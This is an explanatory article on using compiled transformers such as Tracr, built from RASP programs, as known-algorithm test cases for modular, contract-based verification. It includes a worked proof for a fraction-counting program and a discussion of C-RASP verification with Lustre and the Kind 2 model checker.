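# Compiled transformers with known algorithms as tests of modular verification

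## Why build a transformer whose algorithm is already known

A compiled model is a neural network whose weights a compiler has computed from a short program. Nearly all other networks are learned models. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts their weights until the outputs fit a body of data, and nobody decides what any single weight is for. Existing compiled models do small jobs, such as sorting a list or counting letters, that ordinary code does better. They are useful for research because someone testing a method for understanding or checking neural networks can try it on a network whose algorithm is already known.

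One such method is verification, which means proving that a network behaves correctly on every input of some kind, whereas testing covers only a sample. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) compares two tiny networks that show why it helps to know the algorithm first. Both take two numbers, pass them through three hidden units and return one number. The units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The first network computes $\max(x_1 - x_2, 0) + x_2$, and one line of school algebra proves that this is the larger of the two inputs. The second has the same shape but weights like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.03, and Bollig remarks that its function is less clear. It returns values close to the maximum for some inputs (3.049 for 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93), but for −5 and −10 it returns about 5.07, when the maximum is −5. Someone who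 saw only the first three results might reasonably guess that it computes the maximum with a little noise.

### Attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream

The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the sequence. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as an encoding of the token. Each layer then reads from it through a linear map, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth the stream is simply the original encoding plus the sum of whatever the earlier layers have added. (Most transformers also rescale the vector before each read, a complication that Elhage and colleagues set aside.)

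Each layer is either a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) or an attention layer. An MLP handles each position separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a function such as ReLU, and multiplying the result by another matrix. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and only these heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a score for every position it could draw on. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their total, giving positive weights that sum to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions.

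Suppose three positions hold the values 10, 20 and 30, and their scores are 0, 0 and 0.69. The exponentials are 1, 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the output is 2.5 + 5 + 15 = 22.5. If the scores change to 0, 10 and 10, the first position gets a weight of about 0.00002, the other two share the rest equally, and the output is almost exactly 25. With large enough gaps between the scores, a head can average over a chosen set of positions and give almost no weight to the others.

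In symbols, if $X$ is a matrix with one row of residual stream per position, a head adds

$$\mathrm{softmax}(X W_{QK} X^{T})\, X W_{OV}$$

to the stream. The matrix $W_{QK}$ fixes which positions the head draws on. The matrix $W_{OV}$ fixes what it copies from them and in which direction of the stream the copy lands. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable jobs, and a programming language for transformers can treat them as separate instructions.

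### RASP: programs in the shape of a transformer

That language is RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. RASP was meant to give transformers an abstract counterpart, which they lacked. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, already had a natural one in finite automata.

A RASP program is built from sequence operations, or s-ops, which are functions that take the input and return a sequence of the same length. Two s-ops are built into the language. On the input "hey", `tokens` returns [h, e, y] and `indices` returns [0, 1, 2]. Elementwise operations make new s-ops by changing existing ones at each position, so `indices+1` returns [1, 2, 3].

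To combine information from different positions a program needs a pair of instructions, `select` and `aggregate`. The expression `select(indices, indices, <)` compares every position with every other and records where the comparison holds. On "hey" it produces

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each position that is collecting information and a column for each position it might collect from. The row for "y" has ones under "h" and "e", because both come earlier. `aggregate` then takes this table and a sequence of values, here [1, 2, 3] from `indices+1`, and averages the selected values row by row. The row for "h" selects nothing and gets the default value 0. The row for "e" selects only the 1. The row for "y" selects 1 and 2 and gets 1.5. The result is [0, 1, 1.5].

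Each instruction has a counterpart in the network. An s-op corresponds to a value held in the residual stream, and an elementwise operation corresponds to an MLP. `select` corresponds to a head's attention pattern, with high and equal scores for the selected pairs and strongly negative scores for the rest. `aggregate` corresponds to the averaging that the head then performs. The match is imperfect because softmax weights always sum to one, so a real head cannot select nothing, as the row for "h" does, and needs a neutral token to attend to instead. A transformer also cannot run loops whose length depends on the input, so the language has none.

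A RASP program gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads a task needs, since every `aggregate` needs a head, which must come after everything it depends on. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy, but training did not always find the program's algorithm. On one version of a letter-counting task, the learned attention pattern matched the program. On reversing a sequence, the second layer matched, but the first seemed to compute the sequence's length differently. On sorting, transformers with one layer fewer than the program still averaged 99.0%, apparently because they exploited the small alphabet and counted how often each token occurred. When the researchers also penalised departures from the program's attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, the transformers learned patterns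 close to the program's and kept their accuracy. So a transformer can implement the program, but training on the task alone may produce a different algorithm.

Weiss and colleagues could tell how many heads a RASP program needed and how to wire them, but they left the weights out of scope. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then built *Tracr*, a Google DeepMind compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer.

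### Proving a property one module at a time

Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a property $\psi$, verification means proving that $\psi(f(x))$ holds for every $x$ in $\mathcal{X}$ or finding an input for which it fails. A ReLU is either on or off, and fixing the state of every ReLU in a simple ReLU network leaves a linear function that is easy to check. But $n$ ReLUs whose state depends on the input allow up to $2^n$ combinations. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) recount in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, checking ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Complete verifiers repeatedly split the problem into cases, which can take a very long time. Incomplete verifiers quickly compute outer bounds on the network's output, but these bounds are sometimes too loose to show whether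 the property holds.

Transformers are harder to verify than most networks. The yearly competition for verification tools includes a benchmark of small image-classifying transformers, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The models have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three heads. The benchmark's proposers kept them shallow and narrow because larger ones were too hard to verify. For text classifiers, according to *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), exact solvers are infeasible for deep transformers, and the errors of approximate solvers accumulate across attention layers until the bounds give little information. At the scale of large language models, the guarantees that *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) surveys cover filters around the model, statistics over prompts or monitors that run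 during use, but not the worst case of the network's own computation.

Decomposing a network into modules, where a module is any part that a proof treats as one unit, would directly reduce the number of cases to check. In an idealised example, checking a whole network with 40 undecided ReLUs may require $2^{40}$ cases, about a trillion. If the network divides into two modules of 20 undecided ReLUs each, checking them separately requires about two million cases in total.

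Software engineers have divided proofs this way for decades and call it assume-guarantee reasoning. *ScenicProver* (2025) defines its basic unit, the contract, as a pair of an assumption and a guarantee. A component satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stop at a red light. The contract for the brakes and the vehicle is that if the signal "red" comes in, the car stands still within three seconds. The contract for the camera's neural network is that any image close enough to a known picture of a red light gets the label "red". If both contracts hold, the car stops for every such image, and engineers can prove this without modeling pixels and braking in a single system.

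We can do the same inside a transformer. For example, a RASP program can compute the fraction of its input that is the letter e. An elementwise operation writes a flag of 1 at each e and 0 elsewhere, and an `aggregate` over all positions averages the flags. On "hey" the answer is 1/3. In the transformer, an MLP produces the flags and an attention head averages them, and neither has to be exact. We might want to prove that, for three-letter inputs, the result exceeds 1/6 exactly when the input contains an e.

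| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | The stream at each position encodes a letter | The flag it writes is within 0.1 of the correct value |
| Attention head | Each flag it reads is within 0.15 of the correct value | The average is within 0.15 of the true fraction |

The MLP guarantees an error of at most 0.1, which satisfies the head's assumption that the error is at most 0.15. The true fraction is 0 when there is no e and at least 1/3 when there is one, so the result is at most 0.15 in the first case and above 0.18 in the second. The value 1/6, about 0.167, lies between these bounds. Modular verification means proving a contract for each module and deriving a property of the whole from those contracts, as here.

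The argument is still incomplete, because the modules share the residual stream and another head might add 0.5 in the flag's direction. The MLP's contract would still be true of what the MLP wrote, but the averaging head would read the wrong number. The proof also needs non-interference, the condition that no module disturbs values that another module relies on. Susan Owicki and David Gries worked out a similar condition in the 1970s for concurrent programs that share variables. In the example, the gap between 0.1 and 0.15 means that all the other modules together can add at most 0.05 to a flag.

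Contracts also have to carry enough information from one module to the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues regard finding suitable contracts as the main difficulty, and it usually takes laborious work by hand. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and one module computes $y_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. The next module adds the two, which gives $2x_1$, so the result lies between −2 and 2. But if the first module's contract states only that $y_1$ and $y_2$ each lie between −2 and 2, we can prove only that their sum lies between −4 and 4. The stronger contract $|y_1| + |y_2| \le 2$, which also holds, would recover the correct range. Such losses grow with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin made a verifier discard relations of this kind inside parts of a network, its bounds shifted by 2.5 to 6 in four-layer networks and by more than 700 in a six-layer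 one.

Contracts also don't help if two modules interpret the same number differently, for example if one represents "no" as 0 and the next represents it as −1. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore treats the interface between components as something to verify separately.

### The trouble with learned models

Modular verification requires knowing where the modules are, and in a learned model nobody knows this at the outset. Researchers look for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. They find it by experiment, for instance by replacing an internal value with one from another input and seeing how the output changes. Lindner and colleagues point out that this takes a great deal of work and that the resulting account can be incomplete or inaccurate even after careful analysis. Their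 example is the theory of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Later work found that the theory needed amending even for small transformers without MLPs.

It is also unsafe to assume that the components of a learned model don't interfere with each other. A head can write to a part of the residual stream that no other head uses, but nothing forces it to, and space is limited. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the MLPs in earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what others have written, possibly to free up space.

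A failed proof about a learned model is hard to interpret. If a verifier cannot prove the MLP's contract in a learned version of the e-detector, there are several possible reasons. The module boundary may be in the wrong place. For example, an attention head elsewhere may supply half of the flag, which would make the contract false of the MLP even though the whole network finds every e. The verifier may be too weak, as when it can only prove an upper bound of 4 for a quantity that never exceeds 2. Or the property may be false, as the maximum property was for Bollig's second network. A concrete counterexample would show that the contract fails, but not whether the contract described a real part of the mechanism.

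*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes checking narrow claims about an already extracted circuit, such as whether it makes the same decision as a reference program on every input in a declared domain. Some circuits are too hard to encode for a solver, so the solver checks a symbolic stand-in instead. A proof about the stand-in applies to the circuit only to the extent that the two match.

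A compiled model removes the doubt about boundaries. It comes with ground truth, the correct account of what each part computes, because the compiler put each part there for a purpose. Tracr also gives every variable of the program its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others and reserved for that variable throughout the network. If a contract fails on such a model, either the prover is too weak or there is a real error, perhaps in the program or the compiler. Lindner and colleagues compare the usual state of interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever having a familiar object to point it at. They also describe success on compiled models as a minimum bar. These models are simpler and cleaner than learned ones, and a method could work only for that reason without anyone noticing. A method that works on learned models might also fail on compiled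 ones, because it depends on features that only learned models have.

How much this work helps with the networks people use depends on three questions. First, what does a proof about a compiled model establish, beyond the compiler having worked correctly? Second, does the structure that made the proof possible survive gradient descent, whether it is used to train the model further or to compress its variables into fewer dimensions, where they have to overlap? Third, how closely do learned models resemble compiled ones? Learned models may also have parts with stable boundaries that do what a short program would do, or that structure may come only from the programmers.

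## Tracr: from a counting program to weights, and a proof module by module

Lindner and colleagues explain their compiler with a three-line RASP program called `frac_prevs`. The program is small enough to follow down to the weights and then prove correct.

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line flags every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the flags over the selected positions. On "xacx" the flags are [1, 0, 0, 1] and the program returns [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. Despite its name, the program includes the current token in each average, because `<=` also holds when two positions are equal.

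### From three lines to two blocks

Tracr works in six steps. It first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation. The nodes for `tokens` and `indices` have no inputs, and `frac_prevs` comes last.

Tracr next lists the values that each node can take. Every list is finite because the user has to fix the vocabulary and the maximum length before compiling. Tracr needs these lists to decide how to store each variable in the residual stream. A categorical variable gets a one-hot encoding, with one direction for each possible value, a 1 in the direction of the current value and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single direction, and its value is the distance along it. Tokens and positions are always categorical. The flags and the final fraction in `frac_prevs` are numerical, because averaging different one-hot vectors doesn't give a one-hot vector. Programmers mark which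 encoding they want, and categorical is the default.

A list should include every value that can occur, though it may include others. Lindner and colleagues write that their heuristics ensure this, but the released code can omit possible averages. For a flag of 0 or 1 and a maximum length of three, it lists 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 but omits 2/3, the correct value at the third position of "xxa". The omission is harmless in `frac_prevs` because no later block reads the fraction, but it could do harm in a longer program.

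In the third step Tracr translates each node separately into a block of a transformer. An elementwise operation with a categorical input becomes an MLP that works as a lookup table. The one for `is_x` needs a single hidden unit, which reads the direction for the token "x", passes the result through a ReLU and writes it to the direction for `is_x`. A function of two categorical variables needs a hidden unit for every pair of values. The unit for the pair $(i, j)$ computes

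$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i + v_j - 1),$$

where $u_i$ is 1 if the first variable has the value $i$ and $v_j$ is 1 if the second has the value $j$. The unit is therefore 1 when both hold and 0 otherwise, and the second matrix of the MLP looks up the answer for whichever pair is active.

An MLP with a numerical input has to work with a single number, so it approximates the function piece by piece. Its first layer sorts the input into buckets around the listed values, and its second layer assigns an output to each bucket. Two ReLUs are enough to make one boundary. The expression

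$$\mathrm{ReLU}(100(x - t) + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(100(x - t))$$

is 0 when $x$ is below $t - 0.01$, rises steeply, and is 1 when $x$ is above $t$. A block like this is handy in a proof, because it removes small errors. An input of 0.3333 lands in the same bucket as 1/3 and gives the same output. It also makes the missing 2/3 a problem. An MLP with buckets for only the four listed averages would put 2/3 into a neighbour's bucket and return the neighbour's answer.

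A `select` and the `aggregate` that uses it become one attention head. The table of selected pairs goes almost unchanged into the matrix $W_{QK}$, and the `aggregate` determines $W_{OV}$. To handle rows that select nothing, Tracr requires every input to begin with a neutral beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS. A selected pair starts with a score of 1, an unselected pair with 0 and the BOS token with 1/2. Tracr then multiplies all the scores by 100. For five tokens, the scores in `frac_prevs` are

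$$100 \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with a row for each position that collects information and the BOS token in the first column. If a row selects anything, the selected positions score 100 and beat the BOS token's 50. If it selects nothing, the BOS token wins and supplies the default value of 0. Without it, softmax would treat a row of equal zeros as a row that selects everything, as Lindner and colleagues point out in the compiler's documentation. Every row of `frac_prevs` selects at least one position, so the default never comes into play here.

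For counting, Tracr gives the BOS token a score of 1 instead, so the head always includes it. The head then averages a variable that is 1 at the BOS token and 0 elsewhere. If the head selects $w$ other positions, the average is $1/(1+w)$, and an MLP computes $w$ from this average. For example, if the head selects three other positions, it returns 1/4 and the MLP converts this to 3.

Tracr writes all these blocks in an intermediate language called Craft, which Lindner and colleagues compare to assembly language. Craft does linear algebra with named directions. A Craft block can map the direction `tokens:x` to the direction `is_x` without specifying which matrix column either will occupy. This is about the most convenient form a network could have for a proof, because the variable names are still attached to the numbers.

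### Fitting the blocks into a transformer

The fourth step assigns the blocks to layers. A transformer alternates attention and MLP layers, and each block has to come after the blocks it depends on. Tracr finds the longest path from the input to each node, uses that as an upper bound on the layer the node needs, and then looks for blocks that can share a layer. The result is correct but sometimes has more layers than necessary. In `frac_prevs`, the MLP has to come before the attention head, but the architecture begins with attention, so the compiled model has four layers. Lindner and colleagues label them Attn 1, MLP 1, Attn 2 and MLP 2, and Attn 1 and MLP 2 do nothing.

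The fifth step builds the residual stream by putting all the variables' separate directions side by side. The example model has a vocabulary of four letters, room for five positions, and a residual stream with 14 dimensions.

| Directions | Number | What writes to them |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a, b, c, x, BOS and padding | 6 | Input embedding |
| Positions 0 to 4 | 5 | Input embedding |
| `one`, a constant 1 | 1 | Input embedding |
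| `is_x` | 1 | MLP 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | Attn 2 |

Twelve of the 14 dimensions only hold the input. On "xacx", the vector for the letter "a" starts with a 1 in three places: the direction for the token a, the direction for position 1 (counting from 0) and `one`. Attn 1 doesn't change this vector. MLP 1 writes a 0 to `is_x` at the "a" and a 1 at both x's. Attn 2 then writes 1/2 to `frac_prevs` at the "a", and MLP 2 changes nothing. The model's answer is the value in `frac_prevs`.

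The final step turns the Craft description into ordinary weight matrices. Tracr merges blocks that share a layer, splits $W_{QK}$ into a query and a key matrix and $W_{OV}$ into a value and an output matrix, and pads everything to matching shapes. Only this step depends on the particular transformer software, so producing the model in another format requires rewriting only this step.

### What Tracr leaves out

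Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the original RASP work, including sorting and checking parentheses, but they had to rewrite a few. RASP lets a programmer combine two selectors with `and` or `or`, but Tracr does not. Adding the two tables of scores works for `and`. Pairs that both selectors choose get 2, all other pairs get at most 1, and a BOS score of 3/2 separates them. (An earlier draft had this wrong, and Lindner and colleagues thank a LessWrong user for the correction.) The same sum fails for `or` because a pair that only one selector chooses gets 1 and a pair that both choose gets 2, and after multiplication by 100, softmax gives almost all the weight to the 2s. Lindner and colleagues prove that this is a general obstacle for a single head, except for very restricted selectors.

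A programmer can get around this restriction by first building variables whose values are pairs. Two variables with ten values each then need 100 directions, plus an extra MLP to compute the pairs. Tracr does not automate this, partly because it would make the model larger and partly because it would break the one-to-one match between selectors and heads. A prover also uses that match to locate the module boundaries.

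The heads are restricted too. They can compare only categorical variables, and they can copy a categorical value from one position but cannot combine values from several. If a head selects the tokens 1 and 3, the program returns their average, 2, but the network adds half the one-hot vector for 1 to half the one-hot vector for 3, which leaves the component for 2 at zero. Whether this happens depends on the input, so Tracr cannot rule it out by inspecting the program, and when it does happen the compiled model gives a wrong answer without warning. In contract terms, the head is correct only under the assumption that it selects at most one position, which the compiler never checks.

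The larger gap is between RASP and language models. A language model returns probabilities for the next token, and its circuits often raise or lower some of those probabilities, which RASP cannot express. RASP's selectors are also all-or-nothing, so a program cannot make a position count for 70%.

### Two contracts for frac_prevs

The following proof is our own illustration of the method, as Lindner and colleagues do not give a correctness proof for the compiled `frac_prevs` model. The claim is that for every sequence of five letters from a, b, c and x, the number in the `frac_prevs` direction at each position is within some small $\delta$ of the exact fraction. We treat the MLP and the head as separate modules, so we need a contract for each.

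| Module | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 1 | The token directions hold a one-hot encoding | It adds 1 to `is_x` if the token is x and 0 if not, and adds nothing in any other direction |
| Attn 2 | The position directions hold a one-hot encoding, and every `is_x` value is between 0 and 1, with 0 at the BOS token | It adds the average of `is_x` over the current and earlier positions to `frac_prevs`, with an error of at most $\delta$, and adds nothing in any other direction |

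Proving the MLP contract requires checking five cases, one for each letter and one for the BOS token. The hidden unit receives 1 for x and 0 for the other four. ReLU leaves both values unchanged, and the second matrix copies the result to `is_x`. All other entries of that matrix are zero, so the MLP changes nothing else and its output is exact.

The head is only approximately right, because softmax never gives a position a weight of exactly zero. Suppose that $n$ selected positions all have the score $s$, and that $m$ others have scores of at most $s - \beta$. The weight that goes to the others is the sum of their exponentials divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Each of the others contributes at most $e^{s-\beta}$ to the numerator, and the denominator is at least $n e^s$. The total weight $\varepsilon$ on the wrong positions therefore satisfies

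$$\varepsilon \le \frac{m\, e^{s-\beta}}{n\, e^{s}} = \frac{m}{n}\, e^{-\beta}.$$

We still have to turn this into an error in the average. The selected positions share a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$ equally, so they contribute $(1-\varepsilon)A$, where $A$ is the exact average of the selected flags. The others contribute some amount $r$ between 0 and $\varepsilon$, since no flag exceeds 1. The head's output is then $A - \varepsilon A + r$. Both $\varepsilon A$ and $r$ lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$, so the output is within $\varepsilon$ of $A$.

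In Tracr's model the closest competitor is the BOS token, which scores 50 when the selected positions score 100, so $\beta = 50$. The worst row is the first, where the head selects one position out of six and $m/n = 5$. This gives

$$\delta = 5e^{-50} \approx 10^{-21}.$$

The remaining step is to check non-interference, which is easy here because the absent writes appear as blocks of zeros in the weights. The input embedding fills the token, position and `one` directions, and no later matrix writes to them. Only MLP 1 writes to `is_x`, and only Attn 2 writes to `frac_prevs`. The two idle layers write nothing.

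The embedding supplies the one-hot tokens that the MLP contract assumes, so MLP 1 writes exact flags of 0 or 1, with 0 at the BOS token. Nothing changes these flags or the positions before Attn 2 reads them, so Attn 2's assumption holds, and its guarantee is the claim we wanted to prove. Two different fractions with denominators up to five are at least 1/20 apart, so with any error below 1/40, rounding to the nearest such fraction would recover the exact answer.

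The proof needs five cases for the MLP and 30 scores for the head, one for each of five positions against each of six. The flags need no cases because the bound holds for all flags between 0 and 1 at once. There are only $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible inputs, so at this size it would be simpler to run the model on all of them. With 20 positions, the proof still needs only five cases, along with 420 scores, while the number of inputs rises to about 1.1 trillion.

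This saving depends both on finding the two modules and on each module using few variables. In `frac_prevs`, the MLP processes one token at a time, and the head's scores depend only on positions. If a program's selector compares tokens, the selected positions vary with the input tokens. The proof can still check the scores pair by pair, because the softmax bound holds for any $n \ge 1$. It would be harder if many variables jointly determined a score, because each combination of their values could be a separate case.

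### Longer inputs and smaller gaps

The bound $(m/n)e^{-\beta}$ grows with the number of unselected positions. This hardly matters at Tracr's scale, but it would with a gap of only 10. If a head selects one position out of 10,000 and the others all score 10 lower, the unselected positions together get about 31% of the weight, although each gets very little. The gap has to grow with the logarithm of the length to keep the error constant.

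Theorists have studied this problem by asking when softmax attention can imitate hard attention, in which the top-scoring positions get all the weight. Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, prove that it can if the model divides its scores by a temperature that is small enough compared with the gap. They also find better bounds for some patterns of scores. If the scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with every step away from a single peak, the error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}$ times the largest value, however long the input is. So a contract for a head can be much tighter if it describes the whole pattern of scores and not only the smallest gap.

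Yang and colleagues also describe a case in which modules work individually but don't compose. They start from a 2020 theorem by Michael Hahn about softmax transformers whose weights and position encodings stay bounded as the input grows, and whose other operations are suitably smooth. In such a model, changing one of $n$ tokens can change any internal value by only about $1/n$. If one module represents yes and no by values that are $1/n$ apart, and the next requires them to be a fixed distance apart, that requirement isn't met for long inputs.

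The final output of `frac_prevs` behaves this way. A single x in a sequence of length $n$ raises it from 0 to $1/n$. Suppose a later MLP must detect whether any x has appeared, using the two-ReLU step from above, which needs a distance of 0.01 to rise from 0 to 1. The MLP can easily separate 0 from 1/5, but beyond 100 tokens $1/n$ is less than 0.01, and it can no longer separate the two cases cleanly. Tracr avoids the theorem's conditions by compiling a new model for each maximum length, with more directions for longer maximums.

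When two signals are far enough apart, a small MLP can clean them up. Yang and colleagues use

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34),$$

which turns everything up to 1/4 into exactly 0 and everything from 3/4 upwards into exactly 1. Placed after an attention head that is meant to return 0 or 1, it resets the error to zero before the next module. Tracr's numerical MLPs have the same effect. This is a real advantage for modular proofs, since otherwise the errors of every layer would have to fit into the assumptions of the layers after it.

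### Gaps in the proof

The proof applies to one set of weights. Sequences shorter than five letters need no further work, because leaving out later tokens only removes some of the wrong positions. A different vocabulary or maximum length produces a different compiled model, and the checks must be redone. A proof covering all of these models would have to be about the compiler. The contracts check whether the weights match the program, not whether the program computes what its author wanted. For example, the proof would still be correct if the author had wanted the fraction of strictly earlier tokens, which this program does not compute.

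The proof also ignores rounding error. Storing 1/3 as a 32-bit number can introduce an error of about $10^{-8}$, which is many orders of magnitude larger than the $10^{-21}$ from softmax. A proof about the running model would therefore need an error term for rounding, and that term would be by far the largest. Tracr's own tests accept a difference of 0.5% between the model's numerical outputs and the program's, and they force 32-bit precision on hardware that would otherwise use less.

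Exact and rounded arithmetic can even disagree about whether a property holds. Take the statement that the output is 0 as long as no x has appeared. On "aaaax" the first position gives the final x a weight of about $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$, so in exact arithmetic the output is slightly above 0 and the statement is false. A number that small is below the normal range of 32-bit arithmetic, and many processors replace it with 0, which makes the statement true. (Tracr can also compile models with a causal mask, in which no position can see later ones, and then this leak disappears.)

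Layer normalization is a more serious omission from Tracr's models. Most transformers apply it before each read, subtracting the mean of a vector's entries and dividing by their standard deviation. The non-interference argument relies on its absence, because orthogonal directions keep modules from interfering only if every layer reads the stream linearly. In the 14-dimensional model, an ordinary token's vector has three entries of 1 after MLP 1, and an x's vector has four because of the flag. Normalization would turn the 1s into about 1.91 for an ordinary token and 1.58 for an x. The position encoding that Attn 2 reads would then depend on whether the token is an x, even though the two variables occupy separate directions.

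### Does the proof only recover what the compiler put in?

Tracr set one weight to connect `tokens:x` to `is_x`, and the MLP contract confirms that this weight is there. Tracr also set the head's scores, and the proof confirms those too. One could fairly object that this teaches us nothing about `frac_prevs` that we could not have read in its three lines.

For this program I think the objection is right, in that the theorem itself is of little interest. We do the exercise to see how a proof method behaves when we already know the correct answer, and it helps to introduce faults on purpose. Suppose someone changes the idle MLP 2 so that it adds 0.2 to `frac_prevs` at every "a". Both contracts remain true, because MLP 1 and Attn 2 are unchanged, but the model is now wrong. A method that checked only the contracts, and not non-interference, would accept it.

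We can do something similar with the softmax bound by requiring the head's error to stay below 1/40 and lowering Tracr's scale from 100 to 5. On "xaaaa" the head then returns about 0.90 at the first position when it should return 1, so the contract is false and a proof ought to fail. At a scale of 8 the largest error is about 0.019, so the contract is true. But the proof still fails, because the simple bound treats every wrong position as if it scored as high as the BOS token, which gives $5e^{-4}$, or about 0.09. Counting the BOS token separately gives $e^{-4} + 4e^{-8}$, or about 0.020, and the proof succeeds. With a learned model, it would be much harder to tell whether a proof failed because the contract was false or because the bound was too loose.

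A compiler may also produce weights that don't do what the program specifies. Tracr's released code for turning a token into a number applies the ReLU after the lookup table. With this code, a program that assigns 1 to an opening parenthesis and −1 to a closing one would get 0 for the closing one. The tests for this block do not catch the error because they use only positive results. Checking the block against a contract would reveal it at the first negative entry.

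The compiler supplies the contracts along with the weights, so the exercise does not test how to find suitable ones, which Păsăreanu and colleagues regard as the hardest part. It also shows little about how a prover would handle overlapping variables, because Tracr's never overlap unless someone compresses the model.

This tidiness is part of why Lindner and colleagues call compiled models only a minimum bar. They warn specifically about tools that exploit the layout of the residual stream, where each coordinate stands for one value of one variable. Their simplest remedy is to multiply the stream by a rotation matrix and adjust the weights to match, which leaves the model's answers the same but spreads each variable over many coordinates. This would remove most of the blocks of zeros that made non-interference easy to check. A prover given the rotation can undo it and reuse the proof unchanged.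 Otherwise, it has to find the directions of `is_x` and `frac_prevs` from the weights or the model's behaviour before there is any contract to check.

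## Checking the program, and checking the weights against it

A guarantee about a compiled model requires showing both that the program does what its author wants and that the weights compute the program. The proof for `frac_prevs` addressed only the second claim.

*TorchProbe* (2023) compares two established ways to show that ordinary compiled software matches its source. Engineers can prove the compiler correct once, as CompCert's developers did for C, and the proof then covers every program the compiler translates. This takes experts a lot of manual work, and they have to update the proof whenever the compiler changes. Alternatively, engineers can check each output against its source without proving the compiler correct, which is called translation validation. The `frac_prevs` proof was a small check of this kind, done by hand.

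### What C-RASP programs can express

Research on proving the programs themselves correct has centred on C-RASP, a counting-based dialect of RASP that Yang and Chiang (2024) defined in *Counting Like Transformers*. Each rule of a C-RASP program gives every position either a truth value or a whole number. The main operation, written `#`, counts how many positions, up to and including the current one, satisfy a condition. Programs can also add, subtract and compare counts, and combine truth values with "and", "or" and "not". A program accepts a string if its last rule is true at the string's last position.

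This program accepts exactly the strings of balanced parentheses:

```
L  = #(token is "(")
R  = #(token is ")")
V  = L < R
CV = #V
D  = (CV = 0) and (L = R)
```

`V` marks a violation, which is a position where more parentheses have been closed than opened so far. `D` requires equal counts and no violation so far. Both conditions are necessary because in the string "())(", the first position has no violation but unequal counts, while the last has equal counts but follows a violation.

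| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `L` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| `R` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| `V` | no | no | yes | no |
| `CV` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `D` | no | yes | no | no |

The counts are equal at the end, but `CV` can never return to 0 after the violation, so the program rejects the string.

A C-RASP program cannot determine whether a string contains an even number of a's, a task that transformers also fail to learn (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026, *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*). Theorists study C-RASP largely because whether a task has a short C-RASP program seems to predict whether transformers can do it on longer inputs than they trained on. The version that Jiang and colleagues use adds counts over a window of nearby positions and tests such as whether a position is even.

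### Proving a property for strings of every length

Jiang and colleagues built the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. They translate a program into Lustre, a language for embedded control software in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A position in the string becomes a moment in time. The operator `pre` gives a variable's previous value and `->` supplies a starting value. The rule `CV = #V` becomes

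```
Nv = if V then 1 else 0;
Cv = (0 -> pre(Cv)) + Nv;
```

so a count over all earlier positions turns into a running total. Strings end and streams don't, so the translation puts an end marker after the string, followed by a filler symbol forever.

The property to prove is usually another C-RASP program. To show that a program $Q$ accepts every string that $P$ accepts, Jiang and colleagues run the translations of both programs on the same stream and check that if $P$ accepts when the end marker arrives, $Q$ does too. For equivalence, they check that both accept or both reject. They pass the result to Kind 2, a model checker, which tries to prove that the check holds for all inputs or find an input that violates it.

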